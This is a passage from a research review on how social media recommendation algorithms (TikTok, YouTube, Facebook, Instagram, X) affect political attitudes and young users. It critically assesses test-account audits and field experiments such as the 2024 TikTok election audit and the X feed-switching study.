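The columns add up to about 17% for the Democratic accounts and 8% for the Republican accounts, so the 7.5% must be a difference in percentage points. The sums differ by 9 points rather than 7.5, probably because of how the researchers averaged. The Democratic accounts received opposing videos about twice as often as the Republican accounts. Almost all of the difference came from attacks on Democrats, and hardly any from praise of Republicans.

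The imbalance was concentrated in a few subjects. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that 59% of the partisan videos on foreign policy that Democratic accounts received took the Republican side, as did 57% of those on the war in Gaza. The Republican share was also high for immigration and crime. Republican accounts received opposing videos most often on abortion, but even there the share was only 25%. Donald Trump's videos went to Democratic accounts 27% of the time, whereas Harris's went to Republican accounts 15% of the time.

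In all three states, both kinds of account received more videos from their own side as the election approached. Each account lasted only a week, so this trend reflects changes in the app's content or ranking over six months and does not show that TikTok gradually draws individual users into a partisan bubble. Within each account's week, political videos surged straight after training and then became less common, although they stayed well above the level in the untrained accounts.

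### Could popularity explain the skew?

Software that rewards engagement will recommend more Republican videos if those videos are more popular. To test whether this explained the Republican lean of the real recommendations, Ibrahim and colleagues built 48 simulated feeds by drawing videos at random, giving those with more likes, comments or followers a higher chance of selection. The feeds used 16 measures of popularity and three ways of treating older videos. None leaned as Republican as the real recommendations, and in the earlier version of the study most leaned Democratic.

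Another possible explanation is that Democrats engage more with Republican videos than Republicans do with Democratic ones, so the software has learned to show Democrats more opposing videos. Ibrahim and colleagues measured this engagement by the comments each video drew from the opposing side. After they accounted for those comments, Democratic accounts were still 2.8 times as likely as Republican ones to receive an opposing video.

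The tests cover only the measures that TikTok makes public. A typical ranking formula also uses the probability that someone will watch to the end, which outsiders can't see. If attacks on Democrats hold viewers' attention unusually well, a formula that doesn't use political content would still rank them higher. To explain the gap, such a hidden measure would have to differ between the parties far more than the public ones do, because the best combination of comments, likes, plays and shares explained only 5.7% of it. Yasir Zaki, one of the researchers, says in PsyPost's *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds* that differences in how people engage with the videos can't explain the results. The published paper's claim is narrower and better supported: observable engagement can't explain them. It leaves open whether the cause is the ranking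 rules, the supply of videos or something else.

### TikTok's objection to fake accounts

TikTok replied that fake accounts do not reflect how people really use the app. That is a fair objection to treating the percentages as a measure of what young Democrats saw, because the test accounts gave every recommended video much the same attention. A real 22-year-old Democrat who swiped past attacks on her party would probably get fewer of them, or perhaps more if she stopped to argue in the comments.

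The objection is a much weaker explanation for the difference in how the two sides were treated, because the Democratic and Republican accounts were equally artificial and followed the same script. If anything, the Republican accounts had slightly less training, because some Republican channels had published fewer videos. In Texas, the Republican accounts watched 312 training videos on average, compared with 377 for the Democratic accounts.

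The choice of training channels is a more serious problem. Eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to office holders, while the Republican set had more independent creators. TikTok's software may group users by the kind of channel they watch. If people who watch office holders' channels also tend to watch political news from all sides, the Democratic accounts would have received more opposing videos for reasons unrelated to party. Training both groups of accounts on office holders, or both on independent creators, would test this.

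TikTok has real users' viewing records, which could settle much of the argument, but outside researchers have only limited access to its data. After 11 November 2024, TikTok's stricter bot detection also prevented the team from continuing the audit.

Ibrahim and colleagues also surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users to see whether they had noticed a similar pattern. On a scale from 0 to 10, Republicans scored 1.4 points higher than Democrats when asked whether their feed had shifted towards their own party. They also described its political content as more positive and more favourable to Trump. The researchers consider this consistent with the audit, but it is weak support. The questions covered the year from March 2024, which included the months after Trump's victory, when news coverage focused heavily on him and Republicans had reason to be pleased. The sample was 55% Republican and 31% Democratic,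 and its largest age group was 25 to 34, somewhat older than the test accounts.

Neither the audit nor the survey measured belief, so the effect of the skew on young Democrats' opinions is unknown.

### When accounts behave more like people

*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) gave its 68 test accounts something closer to real preferences. The accounts had stated ages of 18 to 24 and American internet addresses. The researchers used a language model to check each recommended video's description and audio transcript against the account's interests. If the video matched, the account watched it to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. Otherwise, the account moved on after a second or two. On 350 videos that the researchers had labelled by hand, the model identified the topic correctly at least 95% of the time and the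 position taken at least 90% of the time.

Each of the first 32 accounts was trained on cooking and on one divisive topic: American politics, vaccines, climate change or the belief that the earth is flat. For each topic, half the accounts took one side and half took the other. Soon about 70% of the videos TikTok showed them matched their interests, but nearly all of those videos were about cooking. A second round of training on the divisive topic made little difference.

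Another 32 accounts trained only on a divisive topic, but they also watched and liked any cooking videos that came up. They scrolled for about an hour a day for 15 days. The table shows how many videos each group of eight accounts received on its topic.

| Topic | Videos received by eight accounts |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| American politics | 5,117 |

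The accounts interested in politics kept receiving many political videos throughout the period, and cooking made up about a quarter of their feeds. For accounts interested in the other topics, cooking eventually dominated the feed. Accounts that trained on videos opposing vaccines received an average of only two vaccine videos each in 15 days. This is the opposite of the feared pattern, in which young adults who show an interest in vaccine misinformation are shown more and more of it. Popularity alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since hashtags about vaccines and American politics had similar numbers of uses. TikTok may deliberately limit some health content, but an outside audit can't confirm that.

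Flat-earth videos were a partial exception. Accounts trained on believers' videos received more flat-earth videos for several days, mostly supporting the theory, before cooking videos became more common. Accounts trained on videos debunking the theory received an average of eight videos on the topic.

On American politics, TikTok mostly showed left- and right-leaning accounts videos from their own side, in similar amounts, with only occasional videos from the opposing side. This gives some support to the company's objection, because accounts that skipped videos they disagreed with received few of them. However, the two audits differ in date and in how the accounts were trained, and a comparison of eight accounts can easily miss a moderate difference between the parties.

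Four further accounts watched and liked political videos from both sides for nine days in January 2026. According to the fitted trend, about 85% of the partisan videos they received leaned left at the start, and about 90% at the end. Pecher and colleagues suggest that recent events in the United States may have made such videos more popular. With a Republican president in office, much of that month's political news would have covered things the left could criticise. Four accounts over nine days can't establish that TikTok has a lasting preference, but the result counts against the idea that it always favours the right.

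Other audits also disagree about which way feeds lean. In another study of the 2024 election that Pecher and colleagues cite, new accounts received more right-leaning content, while established accounts received mostly content from their own side. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* mentions that the same team had found a left-leaning skew on YouTube in 2023. A test-account study is therefore best read as a record of one platform in one period, and a finding from 2024 may not describe what a 19-year-old sees now.

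### Accounts that pose as minors

For several years, campaigners have been opening TikTok accounts as 13-year-olds, the youngest age the platform allows. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *TikTok bombards teens with self harm and eating disorder content within minutes* (2022), such accounts received harmful content every 39 seconds on average. Amnesty International's *France* (2025) reported that teenage test accounts that engaged with mental health videos received videos romanticising suicide within three to four hours.

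In *Recommending Toxicity* (2024), Baker, Ging and Brandt Andreasen of Dublin City University set up ten accounts as boys aged 16 or 18, half on TikTok and half on YouTube Shorts. Some searched for typically male interests such as sport and video games, and others for content hostile to women. All of them received anti-feminist or other extreme content within 23 minutes. The accounts watched such videos when they appeared, and after two to three hours, about three quarters of the recommendations on both platforms were toxic by the researchers' definition. The early videos are the more informative result because even accounts with ordinary interests received them, while the later share depends on the accounts being scripted to keep watching such content.

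*The Looks Trap*, published in December 2026, is about looksmaxxing, an online trend in which boys and young men try to become as attractive as possible, sometimes by dangerous means. *TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos to Fake 13-Year-Old Accounts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the researchers opened six accounts as 13-year-old boys in the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland. To simulate anxiety about body image, they paused on and liked videos about appearance, fitness and muscle building. TikTok recommended 6,781 posts in two hours of scrolling.

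One TikTok test account received harmful looksmaxxing content within eight minutes, and another received suicide and self-harm content within five, according to *Protect Kids from Online Harm*, the Center for Countering Digital Harm's campaign page for its investigation. By the second hour, one in four recommended posts broke TikTok's own policies, for example by promoting extreme diets, dangerous body modification or self-harm. When the researchers simulated worsening anxiety, the accounts received 19 times as many suicide and self-harm recommendations.

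The times of five and eight minutes each come from one account out of six, so they show what can happen to a 13-year-old but not what usually happens. If every account scrolled for the full two hours, each went through a post about every six seconds. The accounts must then have skipped most posts quickly and stopped mainly for videos about appearance, which is a more consistent signal than many real boys would give. The 19-fold increase followed a deliberate change in the script. It is evidence that TikTok responds to signs of distress by showing more distressing content, which is alarming in itself, but not that boys without such worries get similar feeds.

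The figure of one in four also depends on who labels the posts. The Center for Countering Digital Harm, which campaigns for stricter laws, applied TikTok's policies itself. TikTok might well have counted fewer violations. When Plan International UK reported self-harm videos that its own test accounts had received, TikTok ruled every time that they were within its guidelines. An independent panel that labelled the same posts without knowing which accounts had received them would give a more reliable figure.

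Few audits run identical accounts with different ages, which is another reason for caution. One that did found no difference between youth and adult accounts in exposure to harmful content on TikTok, according to Pecher and colleagues' review of earlier work. TikTok may protect adults as well as minors, or it may protect neither, and the other audits of minors make the second explanation more plausible. Age did matter for advertising in the same team's earlier audit. TikTok matched promotional videos to minors' interests five to eight times as strongly as it matched formal advertising to adults' interests.

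Test accounts can't show how many real children have these experiences. Ofcom's figures for 11- to 17-year-olds suggest that many do, though its definition of harm differs from the campaigners'.

### Separating the user's choices from the algorithm's

Someone with strong political views may watch many partisan videos because YouTube recommends them or because they would have looked for them anyway. An audit with invented users can't measure how much each contributes to real viewing. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2024) proposes a method that can, based on pairs of test accounts and a real person's viewing history.

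Both accounts first watch the same videos from a real person's viewing history, so YouTube has the same information about each. One account then plays the videos the person watched next, while the other, the counterfactual bot, follows a simple rule, such as always taking a recommendation from the list beside the video. If the bot ends up with more partisan videos than the person chose, the recommender system is pushing partisan content beyond what the person wanted, whereas fewer would mean the person was choosing more of it than the recommendations alone would have supplied.

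On average, the accounts that relied on recommendations watched less partisan content than the real users had. The difference was largest for the heaviest consumers of partisan videos. The researchers also switched accounts with a partisan history to moderate videos. After about 30 of these, the recommendations beside the video no longer reflected the earlier preference, but those on the homepage changed more slowly. This is good evidence that users' own preferences mattered more than the recommendations on YouTube in those years.

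The study did not look separately at teenagers or young adults, who may have weaker preferences to begin with. It also doesn't show whether the same is true on TikTok. YouTube users often pick the next video from a list, but TikTok plays it automatically, so users make most of their choices by how long they watch. A counterfactual bot on TikTok would have to match, to the second, how long a real person watched each video.

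Researchers can also test how a single source of data affects recommendations. Google, which owns YouTube, collects data about visits to many news sites. In *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube Political and Misinformation*, Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026) tested whether these visits affect YouTube's recommendations. Their 100 test accounts had no stated age and were not signed in to Google. Most opened 20 news articles a day for five days, while a control group opened none. Some used a browser that allows tracking, and others used one that blocks it.

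YouTube's recommendations became slightly more similar in wording to known false claims when browsers allowed tracking, by 0.013 on a scale where 1 means a perfect match, but not when they blocked it. The results are preliminary, and similar wording doesn't necessarily mean misinformation, since a video debunking a false claim will repeat much of its language. But the comparison between browsers suggests that a young person's feed may depend partly on what they read outside the app, which most audits leave out.

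## Field experiments that change the feed

Researchers have changed the feeds of real users by working with the platform, paying users to change a setting, writing browser software that reorders posts as the page loads, or building a copy of the site. All the participants in the experiments below were adults, and in the most informative one their average age was about 50.

### Three months on Facebook and Instagram

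Meta let academic researchers change the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users for three months around the 2020 American presidential election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some of these users from the default algorithmic feed to a chronological one and left the others on the default. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), an article from Princeton's public policy school (SPIA), where Guess teaches.

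People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They also saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends and sources with politically mixed audiences. But the two groups did not differ significantly in political knowledge, polarisation on policy, or affective polarisation. Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one.

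A second experiment in the same project removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Princeton SPIA reports that attitudes again stayed the same, but that people knew less about the news, because more of the reshared posts had come from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the idea that people become more extreme because their feeds show them views they already hold. For a random half of 23,377 adults, they ranked every post from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning lower in the feed. On a typical day, the average person in the control group saw 267 items, 143 of them from like-minded sources. The average person in the other group saw 255 items, 92 of them from like-minded sources. Sources with no clear leaning filled more of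 the gap than sources from the opposing side did.

None of the eight main measures of attitudes, which included affective polarisation, opinions on policy, views of the candidates and belief in false claims, changed detectably. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero, and Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on all of them. One reason may be that only about 7% of what the typical user saw on Facebook was political. Another may be that, for ethical reasons, the researchers removed like-minded posts but did not add any. They warn that adding such posts might increase polarisation more than removing them reduces it.

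### Meta's emergency changes

Meta changed its algorithm while the experiments were running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that the company introduced 63 temporary measures around the election to limit misinformation about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these measures. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy news fell by about 24% as a share of all news views on Facebook after election day. Guess and colleagues had reported that such content was 40.9% less common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. The emergency measures may account for a good part of that difference.

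This weakens the claim that Facebook's usual algorithm shields people from misinformation. It matters less for the results about attitudes, but it does limit what they show. For roughly half of the three months, Guess and colleagues were probably comparing the chronological feed with an algorithmic feed that had unusually little misinformation, so their result can't show that the ordinary algorithmic feed has no effect on attitudes. The experiment with like-minded sources is less affected, because both of its groups stayed on the algorithmic feed and the measures would have reached both.

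Critics have also questioned Meta's role. UCD, the Dublin university where one of the critics works, notes that Meta funded the chronological-feed study and supplied 12 of its co-authors. But under the project's terms, Meta could not block a result, and the lead academic authors had the final say over the analysis and text. According to Courthouse News, Michael Wagner, the independent observer appointed by the project, told the editor of *Science* that the researchers had not widely discussed the emergency measures. Meta replied that it had been open about them.

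Even if Meta had changed nothing, the three experiments would share a more basic limitation: they all took something away from people who already used the platforms. If years of algorithmic ranking had already shaped their opinions and their choice of accounts to follow, three months without it might not reverse the effect.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

X lets its users choose between an algorithmic feed, called "For you", and a chronological one, called "Following". Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this choice to test the effects of switching the algorithm on and off, without the company's involvement. In the summer of 2023 they recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Elon Musk had bought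 the company in 2022 and would endorse Donald Trump in 2024.

Of the 4,965 people who finished, 76% had been using the default algorithmic feed before the experiment and 24% the chronological one. Random assignment therefore produced two groups that switched feeds and two that did not. About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

The table shows each group's results at the end. The policy priorities row shows an average score out of 100 for prioritizing issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The other rows show percentages of people.

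| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 78.9 |
| Republican policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Finds investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Unfavourable to Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
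| Follows a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Follows a political activist | 12.0 | 14.4 | 12.5 | 11.8 |

Among people who started on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised Republican policy priorities by 4.7 points, the view that the criminal investigations of Trump were unacceptable by 5.5 points, and hostility to Zelensky by 7.4 points. These intention-to-treat estimates are all imprecise. The effect on views of the investigations, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 10.2 points. An index combining all the questions on policy and current events is a better guide because it doesn't depend on any one question. It moved 0.12 SD in the conservative direction, with a plausible range of 0.04 to 0.21.

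That effect is about as large as the one a typical persuasive article has on readers immediately after they finish it, which Coppock puts at 0.1 SD. The feed took seven weeks to have this effect, but nobody had designed its posts as a persuasion experiment, and participants could scroll past any of them. People who switched to the algorithm became somewhat more conservative about that summer's news, but their partisanship and hostility to the other party (affective polarisation), which Gauthier and colleagues combined into one measure, did not change.

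Among people who started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no detectable effect on any of these attitudes. This group was three times as large as the group that started without the algorithm, so a small sample can't explain the result. If switching off had reversed the effect of switching on, the combined index would have fallen by about 0.12 SD. Instead it rose by 0.02 SD, and the published p-value implies a margin of error of about ±0.04 SD.

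The table also shows that, after seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithm gave much the same political answers as those who had been using it all along. We would expect this if the algorithm changes people's views once, fairly quickly, and has little further effect. The evidence is only suggestive, since the long-term users differed from the others in other ways.

### What X's algorithm promoted, and who moved

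Several hundred participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see on each feed. The average post had about 13,200 likes in the algorithmic feed and 2,800 in the chronological feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while liberal posts made up 33.0% and 32.0%. Liberal posts were still about twice as common as conservative ones on both feeds, as expected in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans.

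The sources of the posts changed much more. News organisations supplied 26.7% of posts in the chronological feed but only 11.3% in the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. This shift from news organisations to activists may therefore matter more than the conservative posts the algorithm added, although the experiment can't separate the two effects.

The algorithmic feed raised the conservative share of political posts more for Democrats (from 5.4% on the chronological feed to 9.3%) than for Republicans and Independents (from 52.4% to 54.2%). Yet Democrats' opinions hardly moved, and the shift in opinion came mainly from Republicans and Independents. Gauthier and colleagues caution that their sample is too small to test such differences reliably. If the pattern is real, the users whose feeds change most may not be the ones whose opinions change.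 This would limit what can be concluded from audits like the one on TikTok, which found that Democratic accounts received the most opposing videos.

The experiment also doesn't establish why the algorithm favoured conservative content. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that this may be a by-product of ranking by engagement in a period when the most engaging political posts were conservative. An earlier study that Gauthier and colleagues cite provides some support, since it found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content under the previous owners. But it doesn't rule out a deliberate choice by the new owner.

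### How an effect could outlast the algorithm

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. An algorithmic feed includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Suppose it shows a user several posts by a conservative activist, and she likes them and follows the account. If she later switches to the chronological feed, she will lose the algorithm's other recommendations but still see the activist's posts, because she now follows the account.

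Three findings support this explanation. People who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially conservative activists, but no more likely to follow liberal ones. People who switched it off kept following the same kinds of account as before. At the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts in participants' chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher among people who had spent seven weeks on the algorithm than among those who had stayed off it. There was no such difference at the start.

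The last finding is based on only 599 participants who ran the extension at the end, most of whom had started on the algorithm. The second step of the argument, from following an account to changing an opinion, is also an inference, because Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned feeds, not followed accounts. The share of people who followed any conservative account rose by only 3.7 points. If following explains the whole shift in attitudes, either those few people must have changed their minds a great deal, or people who already followed such accounts must have added more of them. It seems more likely that following explains some of the persistence, and that people also remember what they have read.

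A simpler reason why switching off changed so little is that participants never really lost the content that was supposed to have influenced them. Switching off brought back posts from news organisations of both leanings and reduced posts from liberal activists, but it did not significantly reduce the share of conservative posts. Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether do remove that content, and their results fit this explanation. Leaving Facebook for a time in 2018 reduced polarisation. Leaving it before the 2020 election lowered reported support for Trump, although that result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

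### Were the two groups different to begin with?

The two halves of the X experiment involved different people, which allows a rival explanation. People on the chronological feed had deliberately turned the default off. They were slightly older on average (51.6 years compared with 50.1), more often white and university-educated, and more likely to use X for serious news. Perhaps they react strongly to political posts from strangers, and the others would never have reacted much in either direction. In that case the algorithm's effect would be confined to a minority and might not be lasting.

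Gauthier and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first gave more weight to users of each feed who resembled users of the other in age, education and other recorded traits, and the asymmetry remained. They then used the same traits to predict which feed each person would have chosen. People predicted to choose the chronological feed did not respond differently from others, but people who had actually used it did.

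Both tests account only for traits recorded in the survey. An unrecorded trait, such as a wish for control or a dislike of manipulation, could lead someone to turn off the algorithm and also change how they respond to it. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. An experiment could settle the question by switching the algorithm on for a random set of people and, some months later, switching it off for a random half of them. If that half kept their new opinions, the effect would be lasting regardless of their traits.

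### Moving hostile posts up or down

The experiments above compared feeds that the platforms already offered. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) instead used a browser extension that intercepts a user's X feed and reorders it within about three seconds. A language model scored each political post for eight kinds of content, including contempt for the other party's supporters, support for political violence and opposition to compromise. A post that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile.

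In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American adults used the extension for ten days. It changed nothing for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants. For others, it added extra hostile posts that matched their own politics. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed. The study measured how warmly participants felt towards the opposing party, on a scale from 0 to 100.

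| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Change in warmth towards the other party | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Margin of error | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |

Piccardi and colleagues point out that 2 points equals about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. That comparison reflects how slowly the long-term average moves as much as how strong the experiment was, since 2 points on a 100-point scale is a small change. In answers to short questions inside the feed, people also reported feeling less angry and sad when they saw fewer hostile posts, and angrier and sadder when they saw more. These differences had disappeared by the survey after the experiment.

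Unlike in the X experiment on switching feeds, the effects here were about equal in both directions, even though far more posts were removed than added. The average participant had been seeing around 17 hostile posts a day, so one group saw about 15 fewer and the other about four more. If adding four posts really has as much effect as removing 15, that would support Nyhan and colleagues' suspicion that adding content has a stronger effect than removing it. The margins of error are too wide to be sure, and the added posts also differed from the removed ones because the researchers had chosen them to agree with the reader.

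The setting probably made large effects more likely. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain notes that the experiment took place at the most heated stage of an election, among people whose feeds were already full of politics. The expert also notes that it measured only short-term effects.

A later experiment suggests that such effects can persist while the altered ranking stays in place. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, changed what 9,386 adults saw on Facebook, X and Reddit for about six months around the 2024 election. They tested five new rankings. One favoured posts that showed compassion and reasoning and pushed down insults, and another added articles from reliable news organisations. Taken together, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD and narrowed the gap in how warmly participants felt towards the two parties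 by 1.5 points out of 100. They had no detectable effect on news knowledge or on support for partisan violence. The browser extension that changed the feeds worked only on desktop computers, and participants still saw their ordinary feeds on their phones, so changing the feeds on both could have a larger effect.

### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

YouTube's recommendations have a reputation for drawing viewers into increasingly extreme videos. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a website that looked like YouTube, with real videos on gun control or the minimum wage. Across four experiments, 8,883 people watched for an average of 23 minutes.

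The first three experiments tested whether one-sided recommendations change opinions. Participants watched an initial video, then chose each subsequent one from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. In the balanced version, two of the four recommendations agreed with the video just watched and two disagreed. In the slanted version, three agreed and one disagreed. Liberals and conservatives began with a video from their own side, while moderates began with one from a randomly chosen side. Afterwards, everyone answered several questions on the policy. The researchers combined the answers into a scale that can be read as 0 (most liberal) to 100 (most conservative).

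The slanted recommendations mostly had no detectable effect on opinions, although the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 2 to 4 points. The two exceptions came from one experiment on the minimum wage. Conservatives with slanted recommendations ended up 3 points more conservative than those with balanced ones, and moderates who began with a conservative video ended up 5 points more conservative.

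However, the difference between the two versions was small. Slanted recommendations raised the share of like-minded videos that people chose by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. Since each person chose at most four videos, the average liberal watched about a quarter of a video more from their own side, and the average conservative about half a video more. That is very unlikely to have changed many minds. The first video had a clearer effect. With slanted recommendations, moderates who started with a conservative video became more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. With balanced recommendations, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The videos could persuade people, but in 23 minutes the recommendations had little chance to change which videos they watched.

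The fourth experiment, with about 1,000 people, tested the idea of a rabbit hole, in which each video is more extreme than the one before. Participants couldn't choose their videos, much as when YouTube Shorts or TikTok plays the next clip automatically. Some saw a sequence on the minimum wage that became steadily more extreme, and others saw one that stayed at the same level. The two groups ended up with similar opinions. Among moderates, it mattered only whether the videos were liberal or conservative. This is decent evidence that making each video more extreme doesn't make the sequence more persuasive in a single sitting. Liu and colleagues say they can't exclude effects that take months or years, or effects on a small group of susceptible viewers.

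### Why the experiments disagree

X shows much more politics than Facebook. Political posts made up about 7% of a typical Facebook user's feed in 2020. In the X experiments, they made up about a third of what Piccardi's participants saw and nearly half of the feeds that Gauthier and colleagues recorded. A ranking change that affects one political post in ten will therefore alter several times as many posts a day on X as on Facebook. Political interest probably widens the difference, since people who use X for news may pay closer attention to political posts.

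The experiments also measured different things. Opinions about a recent event, such as a criminal investigation, moved when party loyalty did not, which makes sense because people have had less time to settle them. Many of the measures in the Facebook experiments recorded whether people moved towards their own party's position. If a feed made everyone slightly more conservative, Republicans would move towards their party's position and Democrats away from theirs, so the average might not change. Gauthier and colleagues measured whether people had moved to the right, which is the better test if the feed leans one way.

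What people see in place of their usual posts appears to matter more than how long the change lasts, at least within the range tested. Reordering posts on X for seven days had a measurable effect, while three months of a chronological feed on Facebook or Instagram had none. Only the YouTube experiment, in which people spent 23 minutes on a copy of the site, looks too short to answer the researchers' main question.

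The most important difference may well be whether the algorithm was removed or introduced. The Meta experiments removed an algorithm or reduced like-minded posts and found no effect, as did the half of the X experiment that removed the algorithm. The shift towards conservative opinions appeared only when people started seeing posts chosen by the algorithm after a period without them. Nobody has yet run the equivalent test on Facebook or Instagram, so the lack of an effect there is not evidence that those algorithms never influenced anyone.

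Results also depend on when a study takes place. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses records of who retweeted whom to simulate a switch from an algorithmic to a chronological feed. In about a third of the months, the simulated switch increased engagement instead of reducing it. In a commentary quoted in Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker conclude that findings about Facebook may not apply to TikTok, and findings about Twitter four years ago may not apply to X today.

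### How far the results apply to people under 30

None of these experiments included minors, and none gives a separate estimate for adults under 30 among its main results. Some checked whether effects varied with age. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that effects on Facebook varied with age or with how long someone had had an account. Liu and colleagues found no difference by age on their copy of YouTube. Both checks were exploratory, and the overall effects were close to zero. The results are evidence against the idea that only young adults were strongly affected, but they can't show how young adults would respond to a feed that does have an effect.

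The X experiment did find such a feed, but it had too few young participants to measure its effect on them. The average age in the sample was about 50, with a standard deviation of about 15 years. If the ages followed a bell curve, about 9% of the sample was under 30. That would be about 110 of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, or about 55 in each group. The margin of error on a comparison between groups of that size is about 0.37 standard deviations, three times the effect in the whole sample. The data would therefore look much the same whether the algorithm moved young adults twice as much as everyone else or not at all.

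The platform is also less relevant to most young adults, who are much more likely to get news on Instagram or TikTok. The 21,000 Instagram users in the Meta project therefore matter more than the little public attention they get suggests. But the experiment removed the algorithm for them too. No experiment described here changed the feed on TikTok, where a recommender system supplies most of what people watch and the accounts they follow matter less.

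A young person opening a first account is like someone switching an algorithm on, so the 1,206 chronological users on X are a better guide to a 14-year-old's first months on a platform than the tens of thousands of people in the Meta experiments. They are still an imperfect guide because they were experienced users who had already chosen accounts to follow, and those accounts kept supplying part of their feed. A new user follows nobody, so the software supplies nearly everything and can influence the user's first choices. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, also points out that the experiment provides no evidence about people who are new to the platform.

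If the effect lasts because of the accounts people follow, a teenager's feed on the first day may matter more than an off switch offered two years later. A platform could test this by randomly assigning new users aged 18 or 19 to one feed or the other, recording which accounts they follow, and asking about their opinions after a year. With 5,000 people in each group, the margin of error would be about 0.04 SD, small enough to detect an effect a third as large as the one on X.

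## Experiments with online creators and short videos

*How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites a Pew finding that 37% of Americans aged 18 to 29 regularly get news from online creators, compared with 26% of those aged 30 to 49. Four experiments have tested how creators and short videos affect people's opinions. In each, researchers chose the creators or videos but did not change the platforms' algorithms, so the results show the effect of content, not ranking. None of the experiments included minors. One recruited only university students, another only adults aged 18 to 45, and the other two adults of all ages.

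### Five new creators for five months

In August 2024, Chmel and colleagues recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 (average age 32.6) who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. They surveyed participants again shortly before the presidential election and in January 2025. In between, they encouraged most participants to follow five creators who were new to them, drawn from one of three pools of 20.

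The mostly apolitical creators posted about subjects such as food, fashion and celebrities. They also belonged to the Better Internet Initiative, which pays creators to make occasional videos about climate change, health, democracy and the economy. These videos supported no party but had a liberal message, for example that powerful corporations push up prices. The mostly political creators commented on the news from a progressive and often openly Democratic point of view. The non-political creators, who posted comedy, travel or animal videos, served as a placebo. The table shows how a language model classified the videos that each pool posted during the study.

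| | Mostly apolitical | Mostly political | Non-political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos per creator | 118 | 192 | 120 |
| Political videos | 20% | 77% | 10% |
| Videos criticising the Republican Party | 1% | 30% | 0.1% |
| Average slant (1 = most liberal, 4 = neutral) | 3.8 | 2.6 | 4.0 |

A control group received no encouragement. Another group received emails and text messages every two weeks that summarised the programme's themes.

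Chmel and colleagues also varied how strongly they encouraged people to watch. Some participants received only the recommendations, some received $1 for each creator they followed, and some could earn $20 every two weeks by passing a quiz about the creators' latest videos. The quizzes asked about non-political details so the questions would not teach anyone politics. The main results come only from people who were offered the quizzes, about 360 for each type of creator.

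These people reported watching 11 to 15 videos per creator, or roughly 65 in total. Among those who shared their YouTube history, the assigned creators' videos made up about 6% of everything they watched. Viewing was 9.5 times higher in the weeks when a quiz was open, so much of it was revision. But people in both progressive groups kept watching their creators after the payments stopped, which suggests that some had come to like them.

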